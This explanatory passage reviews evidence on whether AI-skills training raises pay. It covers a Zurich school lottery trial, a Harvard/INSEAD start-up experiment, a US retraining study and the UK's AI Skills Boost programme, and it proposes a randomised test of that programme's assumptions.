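No completed trial seems to have offered AI training at random and then measured participants' pay. The closest registered trial is the University of Zurich's *Using Generative AI Well*, which runs in Swiss schools from January 2026 to December 2028. A lottery decides which schools add a 90-minute workshop on generative AI to their normal training in applying for apprenticeships. The researchers will look at students' application materials, their performance in mock interviews and what they do after compulsory school. The trial may show whether better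 use of AI helps young people find an apprenticeship, but a 90-minute workshop is very different from learning machine learning.

In another experiment, summarised by McAulay, researchers at Harvard and INSEAD gave start-ups the same AI tools and technical training, but half the firms also studied how other companies had organised themselves around AI. The firms that did so had 1.9 times the revenue of the rest. Since both groups had the technical training, the result concerns business strategy more than AI skills, and it is about the firms' revenue rather than their workers' pay.

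The largest body of evidence on retraining includes earnings, but the training was not randomly assigned. Marginal Revolution's *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025) describes a study of more than 1.6 million periods of publicly funded American training from 2012 to 2023. The study compared trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI with similar workers who received only help with their job search. The trainees' earnings gains were substantial, but 25% smaller than those of trainees from less exposed occupations. People who aimed for AI-intensive occupations did worse than those who aimed for other occupations. Matching cannot rule out that more motivated people chose training, and the programmes mostly taught ordinary occupational skills.

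Governments are relying on wage premiums from observational studies. The UK government's national training programme, *AI Skills Boost*, cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that the British premium is 7.5% to 8% within occupations. To estimate the programme's economic benefit, the government assumes that training raises workers' output by 1%. A lottery could test that assumption even if the courses are open to everyone. The government could offer paid study time to a random group of workers, check how many more of them complete a course than workers without the offer, and use its tax records to compare the two groups' earnings.
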